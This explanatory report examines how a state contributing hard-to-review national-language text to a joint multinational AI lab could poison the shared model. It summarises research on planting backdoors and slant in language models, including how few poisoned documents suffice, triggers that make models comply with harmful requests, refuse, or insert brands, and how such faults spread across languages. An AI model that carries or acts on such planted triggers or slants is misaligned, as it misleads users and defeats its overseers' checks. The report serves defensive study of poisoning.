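# Poisoning Risk in National-Language Corpora That Only the Contributing State Can Review

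## The problem: training text that rival partners cannot read

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model's training data. It is especially hard to detect when several states, some of them rivals, train one model together and each supplies text in its own language. The only people who can fully understand some of that text may answer to the government that supplied it. A planted fault could then pass the partners' review without anyone outside that government noticing.

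### How a language model learns, and how poisoning exploits it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a fragment of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Builders set the weights by training the model on a large collection of text called the training corpus. After each prediction, a program compares it with the actual text and shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable next time. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 words of English, and often fewer words in languages that were rare in the data used to build the software that splits text into tokens.

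The long first stage of training is called pretraining. Its corpus runs to billions or trillions of tokens, far more than any staff could read, so developers use software to remove duplicates, spam and gibberish. Fine-tuning is a much shorter, later stage that uses selected examples to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. People can review all or much of a fine-tuning set. Text that a state contributes in bulk would go mostly into pretraining, where people read the smallest share of the text.

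A poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to give the model a behaviour its builders do not want. That behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model seems normal. The behaviour may also be a slant, a general bias in the model's answers that needs no trigger, such as a habit of favouring one side's account of a border dispute. Training processes every document the same way, regardless of who wrote it or why.

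Poisoning differs from ordinary national outlook in its intent, which reviewers cannot see in the text. Partners want text from many countries partly because it changes the model. Teams in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, an effort to train shared models across countries, tried to produce such changes by continuing to pretrain a model on culturally grounded text. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A lab that welcomes such effects still has to distinguish the ones it asked for from the ones somebody planted.

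### Why states would bring their own text

In this report, a joint lab is an organisation in which several states, some of them rivals, train one AI model together. The contributing state is the one that supplies a given body of text, and a national-language corpus is a body of text in a language or dialect used mainly in that state.

Training text in many national languages is scarce. The languages of low- and middle-income countries are under-represented online, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). *AI's English Problem* (Kumar and Mukherjee, 2026) classes even Odia, Gujarati and Assamese as low-resource languages, meaning that little usable training text exists, although they have about 50 million, 90 million and 15 million native speakers respectively. Commercial developers have the same shortage. A senior Anthropic manager acknowledged that the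 company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", the Associated Press reported in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026). Translating English text into these languages only partly makes up for the shortage because, as the Coalition on Digital Impact notes in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, a model can translate a language without representing the people and knowledge behind it.

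Governments have their own reasons to take part. A mid-sized state that wants a strong model in its own language can hardly build one alone, since the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). States can also lose access to foreign models. India's campaign for home-built models gained momentum after the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models on 12 June 2026, as Mint reported in *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. Prestige also matters. When BharatGen, India's government-funded model builder, committed to Tapestry that month, the Indian government's chief scientific adviser presented the project as a reflection of the "collaborative, self-reliant innovation" his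 country was advancing (AI Alliance, 2026).

In some languages, the state is a major collector of training data. Bhashini, an Indian government programme, has produced more than 4,500 language training datasets, according to Kumar and Mukherjee, who work for it as consultants. When text in a language is scarce, a joint lab gains more from a state's contribution but has less independent text to check it against.

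### What exists, and what remains a proposal

Tapestry is probably the nearest thing to a joint lab in operation. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, announced on 1 September 2026 that four sites across India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, while each site kept its own data. The members are institutions, not governments, but the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) describes talks with Vietnam's leadership about building a national model through the consortium.

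OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* promises open models and open data for European languages. On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that is to use public computing capacity. It focuses more on simulation, models of the physical world and tools for science than on chat assistants, and at the launch it had neither a director nor its legal bodies, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

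The other projects are still only proposals. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" pool specialised data, data cleaning and pretraining. Public AI (2025) proposes a multilateral lab called "Airbus for AI". Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts them into five concepts and finds no consistent view of what such a body would be for.

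A joint lab with rival members is still hypothetical, since none of the working projects has strategic rivals such as the United States and China as partners. Tapestry comes closest. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, Jie Tang of GLM, a Chinese family of models, and Rick Stevens of Argonne, an American government laboratory, both attended its planning workshop in May 2026, in person or online, but attending did not commit them to anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a proposal for a project led by the United States and its allies, with "agreements with adversaries" as the last phase.

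### Nobody appears to have published review rules

No multinational project appears to have published rules on who must read a partner's text, in what language, and for what signs of tampering.

The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry requires each contributor to describe its own data, including its provenance, ownership, licence, privacy status, quality, jurisdiction and permitted uses. The *Tapestry Dataset Submission Proposal* invites "sovereign" and "local-only" datasets and, at this stage, collects only descriptions. For a separate collection of open datasets, the AI Alliance's *How We Process Datasets* announces a plan to check submissions against a specification, with technical details to follow. According to the *Project Tapestry* technical site, the project's provisional data governance group still has to define what partners may expect on provenance and quality. The project has set autumn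 2026 as its target for turning version 0.1 of its requirements into a framework that partners can sign.

The EFAI launched with no one in place to write such rules. OpenEuroLLM may have internal ones. If it releases its data openly as promised, any outsider could inspect it, which would be valuable, but no one would be required to.

Tapestry makes this problem harder because partners may never receive the text. The workshop considered four ways to contribute: open data, data that the consortium may train on but not pass on, data that stays on the contributor's machines while only the resulting weight updates are shared, and data used only in a partner's private version of the model. When only updates are shared, partners can test how an update changes the model, and the workshop discussed letting reviewers reject or roll back single updates, but nobody can read the training sentences in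 the update itself. Reviewing a national-language corpus requires the contributing state to hand over the text.

### Two reasons why outsiders cannot check a text

Sometimes few outsiders know the language. This depends less on how many people speak it than on language exclusivity, the share of its speakers who live in one state. A language with 50 million speakers, nearly all in the contributing state, may offer the partners very few outside readers, meaning fluent reviewers who do not answer to that state. Software is also least proven for these languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that many languages with millions of users appear in only one evaluation benchmark, so a lab may not know how well its own tools handle the text. Partners can ease a shortage of readers with money and time.

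Sensitive material poses a different problem, which can arise even in a widely read language. Foreign reviewers could read every sentence of a ministry archive in Spanish and might still miss that a memo has the wrong office approving an order, or that a place name refers to a massacre. Military records pose the same problem, as does material in or about a minority language, where a word that seems mild may be a slur to people who know its history. WAM's *Global organisations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports a warning from signatories of a language-access pledge that dialect, slang, idiom and cultural context can all change what a text means. The Associated Press account gives an example from Malawi, where poor language data could lead a model to translate a pregnant woman's report that her water has broken as "thrown away water", which would not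 alarm a reviewer who saw only the translation.

The contributing state may also restrict who sees sensitive text. Michitaka Tsuda, who presented a Japanese data-sharing scheme at the Tapestry workshop, pointed out that legal, commercial or cultural constraints often prevent organisations from moving their most valuable data into a central pipeline. These constraints are often genuine, but they also suit a state with something to hide, and the two cases look alike to outsiders.

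A police archive in a border dialect would present both obstacles. They still need separate treatment, because hiring more fluent readers does little to clarify a document whose meaning depends on facts only the ministry knows.

### Why a rival's assurance does not settle the matter

The contributing state can vouch for its text. Suppose the partners put the chance that it has poisoned the corpus at 5% (an invented figure). An honest state would certify the text as clean, and so would a dishonest one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of poisoning given the certificate is

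0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05,

which is where the partners began. Now suppose that outside readers would find a planted fault 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they report nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95), or about 2%. The readers' report is informative because a poisoned corpus would often have produced a different one.

A signed declaration makes lying riskier for a state's reputation, but only if the lie can be caught, which is unlikely when outsiders cannot read the text. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats reputational damage as the main reason great powers would keep a treaty capping AI training, at least where no signatory can halt another's work. Finke also observes that evidence trusted by all signatories can be hard to produce, and cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose members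 accepted international inspectors. Weapons material is not text, but the same reasoning applies, because states that feared one another did not settle for declarations.

A sincere assurance can also be wrong. A contractor or a single official could insert documents without the government's knowledge, or a ministry could collect web pages that a stranger had already corrupted. The AI Alliance limits the web-crawled datasets it accepts because their provenance and licences are often mixed. *Data Provenance in AI*, from the Data Foundation, recommends better record-keeping, partly as a defence against poisoning. Such records would help to trace corrupted text afterwards, but they would not show beforehand whether the text is clean, and partners in a joint lab already know which state sent it.

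An honest contributing state also benefits from outside readers, because without them it has no good way to clear itself of suspicion when the shared model misbehaves in its language.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a joint lab has a corpus of 260 billion tokens, which is small compared with the trillions used to train the largest models. One state supplies 2.6 billion of these tokens, as 2.6 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, all in its national language. The other contributors together supply only 0.3 billion tokens in that language.

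| Text in the joint corpus | Tokens | Share of the joint corpus | Share of text in the national language |
|---|---|---|---|
| National language, from the contributing state | 2.6 billion | 1% | about 90% |
| National language, from everyone else | 0.3 billion | about 0.1% | about 10% |
| All other languages | 257.1 billion | about 98.9% | none |

The state supplies a small share of the whole corpus but nine in ten of the tokens in its own language, so most of what the model learns from that language comes from one government.

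Reading every document is not feasible. At three minutes each, 2.6 million documents would take 130,000 hours, or about 80 years for one full-time reader. In published experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That would be roughly one document in ten thousand here. When a passage in the state's text looks odd, the lab can compare it only with the other 0.3 billion tokens, which may come from émigré newspapers and foreign broadcasters' websites.

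## What poisoned text can do and how much of it is needed

To a fluent reader, a poisoned document might look plainly broken, like an ordinary article that argues for one side, or not odd at all. These kinds of poisoning differ in who could catch them and in how much poisoned text they need. Some depend on the number of poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounds them, while others depend on the poisoned share of the corpus and can be diluted with clean text.

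### Text that looks wrong

The most carefully measured effect of poisoned text is gibberish output, which any fluent reader would spot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to see how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, chose a low-stakes behaviour that it could measure without fine-tuning. The model should produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it.

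The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. In extra runs, the team trained the two smaller models on half or twice their usual amount, which brought the smallest corpus down to 6 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and repeated every set-up three times.

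The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the writing was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the backdoor did not work in any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the poisoned share of the corpus was more than twenty times smaller.

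Earlier work assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited by Souly and colleagues, poisoned 0.1%. The joint corpus in the worked example is the same size as the 13-billion-parameter model's, so 0.1% of it would be 260 million tokens. To poison that many, the contributing state would have to corrupt a tenth of everything it supplied, instead of one document in ten thousand. Corruption on that scale would be hard to hide from even a casual outside reader.

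The reason dilution fails is less certain. Larger models are trained on more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the second effect offsets the first.

They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, a switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had about the same success rate in runs trained on the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the share. The poisoned model also scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

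Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A formula fitted to the results gives a success rate of 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k), where n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. By that formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. The exact figures are unreliable because, as the team warns, many formulas fit such data about equally well, but the raw results also show that n has only a weak influence.

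Safety fine-tuning might remove a backdoor, but the team did not test it on the gibberish backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the models poisoned with the language-switch backdoor on German questions answered in English. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In a version of GPT-3.5 that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. This was a favourable test because the team knew which behaviour it had planted and trained directly against it, which a joint lab could not do without knowing what had been planted.

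Other evidence on persistence is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that in models of up to 7 billion parameters, gibberish backdoors survived later fine-tuning, but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining. Anthropic's account of the 250-document study adds that the study's pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

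*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of French-English models that is closer to current training scale. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, roughly 8 to 15 times the largest corpus in the 250-document study. The team, at the French research institute Inria, planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining text, one meant to switch the model from English to French and the other from English to German. They used 25,600 samples for each trigger, showed the model every sample once, and released the models, data and intermediate versions so that others could practise detection on them. The study cannot show whether a few hundred documents would be enough at this scale, because each trigger had about a hundred times as many. For a joint lab, Gaperon is mainly useful for testing detectors, because the planted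 triggers are known.

All the pretraining backdoors described so far leave visible signs in the text. A fluent reviewer would notice a page that turns into random fragments or changes language mid-passage, and a software filter might well catch it too. The language switch is easier to overlook in a country where people mix two languages in ordinary writing.

Filters hinder outsiders far more than they hinder contributing states. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in website comment sections would reach a training corpus. About 3.4% of the sampled web pages carried comments. Of simulated comments on such pages, 72% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the language and quality filters of one open pipeline. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the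 corpus from about 0.13% of pages. An outsider who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would therefore have to try between 100,000 and a million pages.

A contributing state avoids most of the difficulty of getting poisoned text into a corpus, because it supplies the documents itself and, as a partner, may know which filters the lab uses. Anthropic argued that publishing the 250-document result gave attackers little help, because their real difficulty had always been getting text into the corpus. That argument does not apply to a joint lab, where members are expected to supply text.

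Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims, written as ordinary sentences, kept their meaning.

### Natural text that pushes a view

The best evidence on slant comes from text that a government wrote for its own citizens, not for language models. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of cleaned web pages.

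More than 3.1 million of some 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state's text, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the leader or institution, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The researchers consider these figures underestimates because their two collections hold only part of what the state writes or shapes.

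Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a lab that blocked those sites would have kept most of the matches. This also makes a joint lab's comparison text less reliable. If some of the 0.3 billion outside tokens in the worked example came from the open web, part of that supposedly independent text may repeat the state's own wording.

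Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not public, so the researchers gave several of these models the first half of phrases typical of the state's text and counted how often they finished them almost word for word. Depending on the model, they did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases common on the Chinese web generally. They had probably trained on such text too.

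Presence in the corpus does not prove an effect on answers. To test for one, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three corpora:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length
- a random sample of Chinese web text from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated documents

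They trained on up to 64,000 documents from each corpus, saved a copy of the model every 6,400 documents, and gave every copy the same fine-tuning on English instructions. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the altered copy's answer or the original model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

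All three corpora raised the score, and the scripted articles raised it most. After training on only 6,400 of them, the altered model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, as did the copy trained on 64,000 general web documents. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country. The copy trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but described China as a hybrid system.

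The second corpus covers the same events in the same period and also comes from controlled media, so exposure to Chinese news alone cannot explain the extra effect of the scripted articles. That effect seems to come from something in the scripted wording itself, perhaps its consistency.

The experiment did not closely match how developers train a large model. The researchers introduced the documents after normal pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. The method also adjusted only a small added set of weights. Repeating the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 eases one concern, but the researchers present their work as showing a plausible mechanism and do not claim to have measured what happens inside commercial models.

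Nobody wrote these articles to change a model, so they weren't poisoning in the sense that matters to a joint lab. But a state that wanted to slant a model could use the same material, and a fluent outside reader would find nothing wrong with any single article. The slant would come from the mixture, so reviewers who check documents one at a time could approve every one and still let it through.

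### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested a narrower kind of opinion under tighter control. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 of these into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They kept 20 others for testing and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the planted side. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%, where 50% would mean no preference.

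At the highest dose, every model rose to between 71% and 74%. The lower doses give a rough indication of whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training text, because the larger models also trained on more text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means twenty times as many poisoned tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. The table sorts the results for three of the five model sizes by the approximate number of poisoned tokens, calculated by multiplying the poisoned share by the model's total training tokens. The changes are percentage points above a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

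| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Share of all tokens | Change after pretraining | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
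| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect follows the number of poisoned tokens fairly closely and levels off at about 20 points. Roughly 260,000 to 280,000 poisoned tokens moved a small model by 9.5 points and a model eleven times its size by 11.1, although the poisoned share of the training data differed tenfold. The two intermediate sizes fit the same curve with some scatter. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study was not designed to separate the effect of number from that of share, and model size changes along with both.

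Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, with no poisoned content, removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The most natural-looking format, planted text without question-and-answer labels, did worst. It moved the largest model by 18 points after pretraining but had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

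This is encouraging for a joint lab, but the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. The slant lasted less well in larger models, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in them. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different faults planted at different stages, but neither shows what a slant planted in pretraining would do in a model a hundred times larger. The fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with cars, aircraft or vaccines, so general training in how to answer seems to have been enough to remove a weak preference.

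### Traits that no reader can see

Some faults leave no visible trace in the text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived every text-level check they tried, and that its strength depended on the share of affected examples, not their number. They worked with fine-tuning data, whereas a state would mostly supply pretraining text. A fluent outside reader is no better placed than anyone else to detect this kind of fault.

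### Why number matters for some faults and share for others

A simple model helps to explain the pattern in visible text. Suppose that p documents in the corpus follow a given cue with the planted behaviour, and c documents follow the same cue with something else. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would produce the planted behaviour after that cue with probability

p / (p + c).

The cue for a backdoor is a trigger that clean text practically never contains, so c is zero and the probability is 1 however large the rest of the corpus grows. The attacker then only needs p to be large enough for the model to learn the link during training. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough.

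An ordinary question is the cue for a slant, and many clean documents may answer that question. In the worked example, suppose that one document in a hundred deals with a border dispute. The state then supplies 26,000 documents on it in its own language, and everyone else supplies 3,000. If all the state's documents take its side and none of the others do, the probability of a slanted answer is 26,000 / 29,000, or about 90%. Another 23,000 outside documents on the dispute would reduce it to 50%. Those documents would not weaken a trigger, because none of them would contain it.

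Planted preferences fall between the two. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault on rural roads, so c is small and the planted text has little to compete with. That would explain why the number of tokens seems to matter more than the share. The formula is crude, since real models also generalise from one topic to another and are trained on other languages. Whether a fault spreads from one language to others needs separate evidence. Waight and colleagues did not test dilution either. They added documents from one corpus at a time to a model with little Chinese, and never held the number of scripted articles fixed while adding contrary ones.

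Still, based on the evidence, they expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a large body of one kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A ministry's archive in a national language could easily meet all these conditions. Graf and colleagues also warn that poisoned text can more easily saturate what exists online in a smaller language.

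For a joint lab, then, the risk of slant depends mainly on the state's share of the text on a given subject in its own language, not on its 1% share of the whole corpus. The state may supply 90% or more of the text on the subjects its government cares about most. A contribution cap, or more outside text on those subjects, could lower that share, but neither would do much against a few hundred documents containing a trigger.

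## Whether poison in one language reaches the others

A planted fault that stayed in its own language would mostly harm people who use the model in that language, most of whom may live in the contributing state. If it spread to other languages, every partner would have a stake in text that its own staff cannot read. Since 2024, several teams have measured how often planted behaviour spreads between languages. Their figures range from 0% to almost 100%, partly because they tested very different things.

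### How a fault could spread

A multilingual model uses one set of weights for all its languages, so training it on Malay text can also change its answers in English.

The languages may also share word pieces. Developers usually give a model a single vocabulary of tokens, and related languages have many of these in common. "Teh" means tea in both Malay and Indonesian, so training on Malay sentences about tea also changes how the model handles Indonesian ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, explain how poison could exploit this. A translation model estimates

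p(t | s, c, l),

the probability of a translated token t, given the source token s, its context c and a label l that identifies the language. Normally c and l help the model to tell a Malay word from the same word in Indonesian. With enough poisoned examples, s may come to outweigh both, and the planted translation then appears under other language labels too.

A planted behaviour could spread between languages even if they share no word pieces, because a model trained on several languages tends to represent words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "perro", as similar lists of numbers. If the model links the behaviour to the trigger's meaning rather than its spelling, a translation of the trigger can also set it off.

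Useful skills do cross languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards correct answers. Much of the gain from training in one language carried over to reasoning tasks in others, though less so in Swahili and Telugu. In two models, Bengali training, not English, helped Chinese most.

Models also have parts that serve particular languages, which might confine a fault. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines whether planted triggers use those parts in the Gaperon models that Godey and colleagues deliberately poisoned. The mechanism makes spread between languages plausible but does not predict how far a given fault would spread.

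### Translation models in 2024

Wang and colleagues trained models to translate among English, Javanese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil, using 98.8 million sentence pairs. They added 1,024 poisoned pairs, about 0.001% of the total, to the Malay–Javanese data. The poisoned pairs were meant to make the models produce a particular wrong word when the source sentence contained a trigger word. The team then tested Indonesian-to-English translation on 100 Wikipedia sentences per trigger.

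Between 13% and 20% of those attempts succeeded, depending on how the team made the poisoned pairs. The 20% figure, which the paper's summary highlights, came from altered Indonesian–English sentences that the team had filed among the Malay–Javanese data, so the poison was already in the data for the languages it reached. When the team altered real Malay and Javanese sentences instead, the rate was 13% to 14%, which is the better measure of spread.

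Misfiled sentences are also easier to catch. The team scored the data with language-identification software and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%, which removed about half of the misfiled sentences but at most a quarter of the others. Poison in real Malay and Javanese sentences also left ordinary translation scores almost unchanged.

The team then varied the number of poisoned pairs. Adding more raised the success rate in Malay–Javanese but made little difference in Indonesian–English. If that holds more widely, a state could not count on spreading a fault further by supplying more poisoned data.

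In a separate test, Wang and colleagues poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with triggers in Tamil script. About 90% of attempts succeeded when the model translated from Tamil into Javanese, about 62% from Tamil into English or Indonesian, and none from English into Indonesian. The team attributes the last result to the fault not passing to words with the same meaning in another alphabet. That protects an English speaker who never types the Tamil word, but the test gives little evidence about what happens when someone who knows the trigger pastes it into an English request.

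The team lists three limits of its study. Malay and Javanese only stand in for languages with truly scarce data, the study covers only six languages, and dedicated translation models are built differently from chat models.

### Chat models from 2024 to 2026

In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning during instruction tuning, fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. They used 5,000 training examples in each of 12 languages and altered 20% of the examples in one language, or 1.7% of the whole set. The altered examples taught the model to answer a trigger sentence with a hateful phrase, a refusal or a brand name. The team then translated the trigger into the other languages and counted how often it produced the same behaviour.

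Poison spread unevenly in BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. Poisoning Chinese data produced the hateful phrase in more than half of triggered English and Vietnamese requests, but a planted brand name spread less easily. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese together produced the hateful phrase in 71.3% of cases on average, and in more than 98% of cases in several languages, including English. For all the behaviours, the poison spread least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which the team attributed to their absence from BLOOM's pretraining text.

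He and colleagues also fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a single language with 20% of the examples poisoned. Poisoned Chinese examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 88.7% of triggered requests, averaged over 12 languages. GPT-4o refused an average of 99.5% when the poisoned examples were in French and 99.7% when they were in Chinese.

The paper's best-known figure, an average of 99% across 26 languages, comes from a test that kept the request and trigger in French or Chinese and changed only the language of the answer. The result shows that GPT-4o could express the planted refusal in almost any language, but not that a trigger in any language would cause that refusal.

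BLOOM and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so these results are mostly of historical interest. In later tests, other models often behaved differently.

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate how toxic a sentence is. In one language at a time, they altered 3.3% of the examples so that a meaningless pair of letters made the model rate a harmless sentence as toxic. They then tested the same letters in six languages.

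They report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for Aya Expanse. Those averages overstate the spread because they include the language the team poisoned. Without it, the averages fall to about 66%, 11% and 1%. The table shows the success rate in the poisoned language, then the average over the other five, calculated from the paper's results for each language pair.

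| Poisoned language | Gemma: same language | Gemma: other five | Llama: same language | Llama: other five | Aya: same language | Aya: other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 94% | 69% | 21% | 51% | 1% |
| Spanish | 100% | 94% | 32% | 4% | 63% | 1% |
| Italian | 99% | 82% | 56% | 20% | 60% | 1% |
| German | 100% | 65% | 60% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Portuguese | 100% | 63% | 54% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
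| Hindi | 87% | 1% | 64% | 17% | 87% | 1% |

In Gemma, the most exposed model, Spanish poison succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases in every other language. Hindi poison succeeded in 87% of cases in Hindi and in fewer than 2% in any other language. A joint lab might take this as a sign that poison in a language unlike the model's main ones doesn't spread to other languages.

Llama's results contradict that reading, because Hindi poison reached German in 36% of cases and Portuguese in 25%. In Gemma, Hindi poison almost never reached other languages, but English or Spanish poison reached Hindi in 93% of cases, so Hindi speakers were still exposed to faults planted in other languages.

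Aya's 1% may not be spread at all, since a model that rates toxicity will sometimes misjudge a harmless sentence without any trigger.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated the TuBA experiment on three newer but smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples, split equally among English, Chinese and French, after replacing 200 of the English or Chinese examples with ones that promoted a brand. They either inserted the brand at random or had GPT-5.1 write it in naturally. They then tested the two languages they had not poisoned, which gave 24 cross-language cases, and the attack's success rate was 0% in all of them.

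This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, English poison succeeded in only about 1% of English cases, so there was hardly any planted behaviour to spread. Chinese poison succeeded much more often in Chinese, so the zeros for Chinese poison are more informative. The team also used the brand-name behaviour and poisoned one language at a time, a combination that had spread poorly in BLOOM. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may not link their languages closely enough for a backdoor to spread between them.

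### Slant and false facts

Faults without a trigger seem to cross languages in a weaker form. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on English text that repeated answers to simple factual questions, some of them wrong, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When at least 90% of the extra text gave wrong answers, the models chose them more than 55% of the time.

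The team then asked the same questions in Russian, using a native speaker's translations. Correct answers became rarer in both languages. In English the model increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian it more often gave an answer that was neither correct nor planted. The loss of accuracy therefore carried over to Russian more reliably than the false claim did. However, the extra training text contained only these questions and answers, so the false material was far more concentrated than anything a state would be likely to slip into a large corpus.

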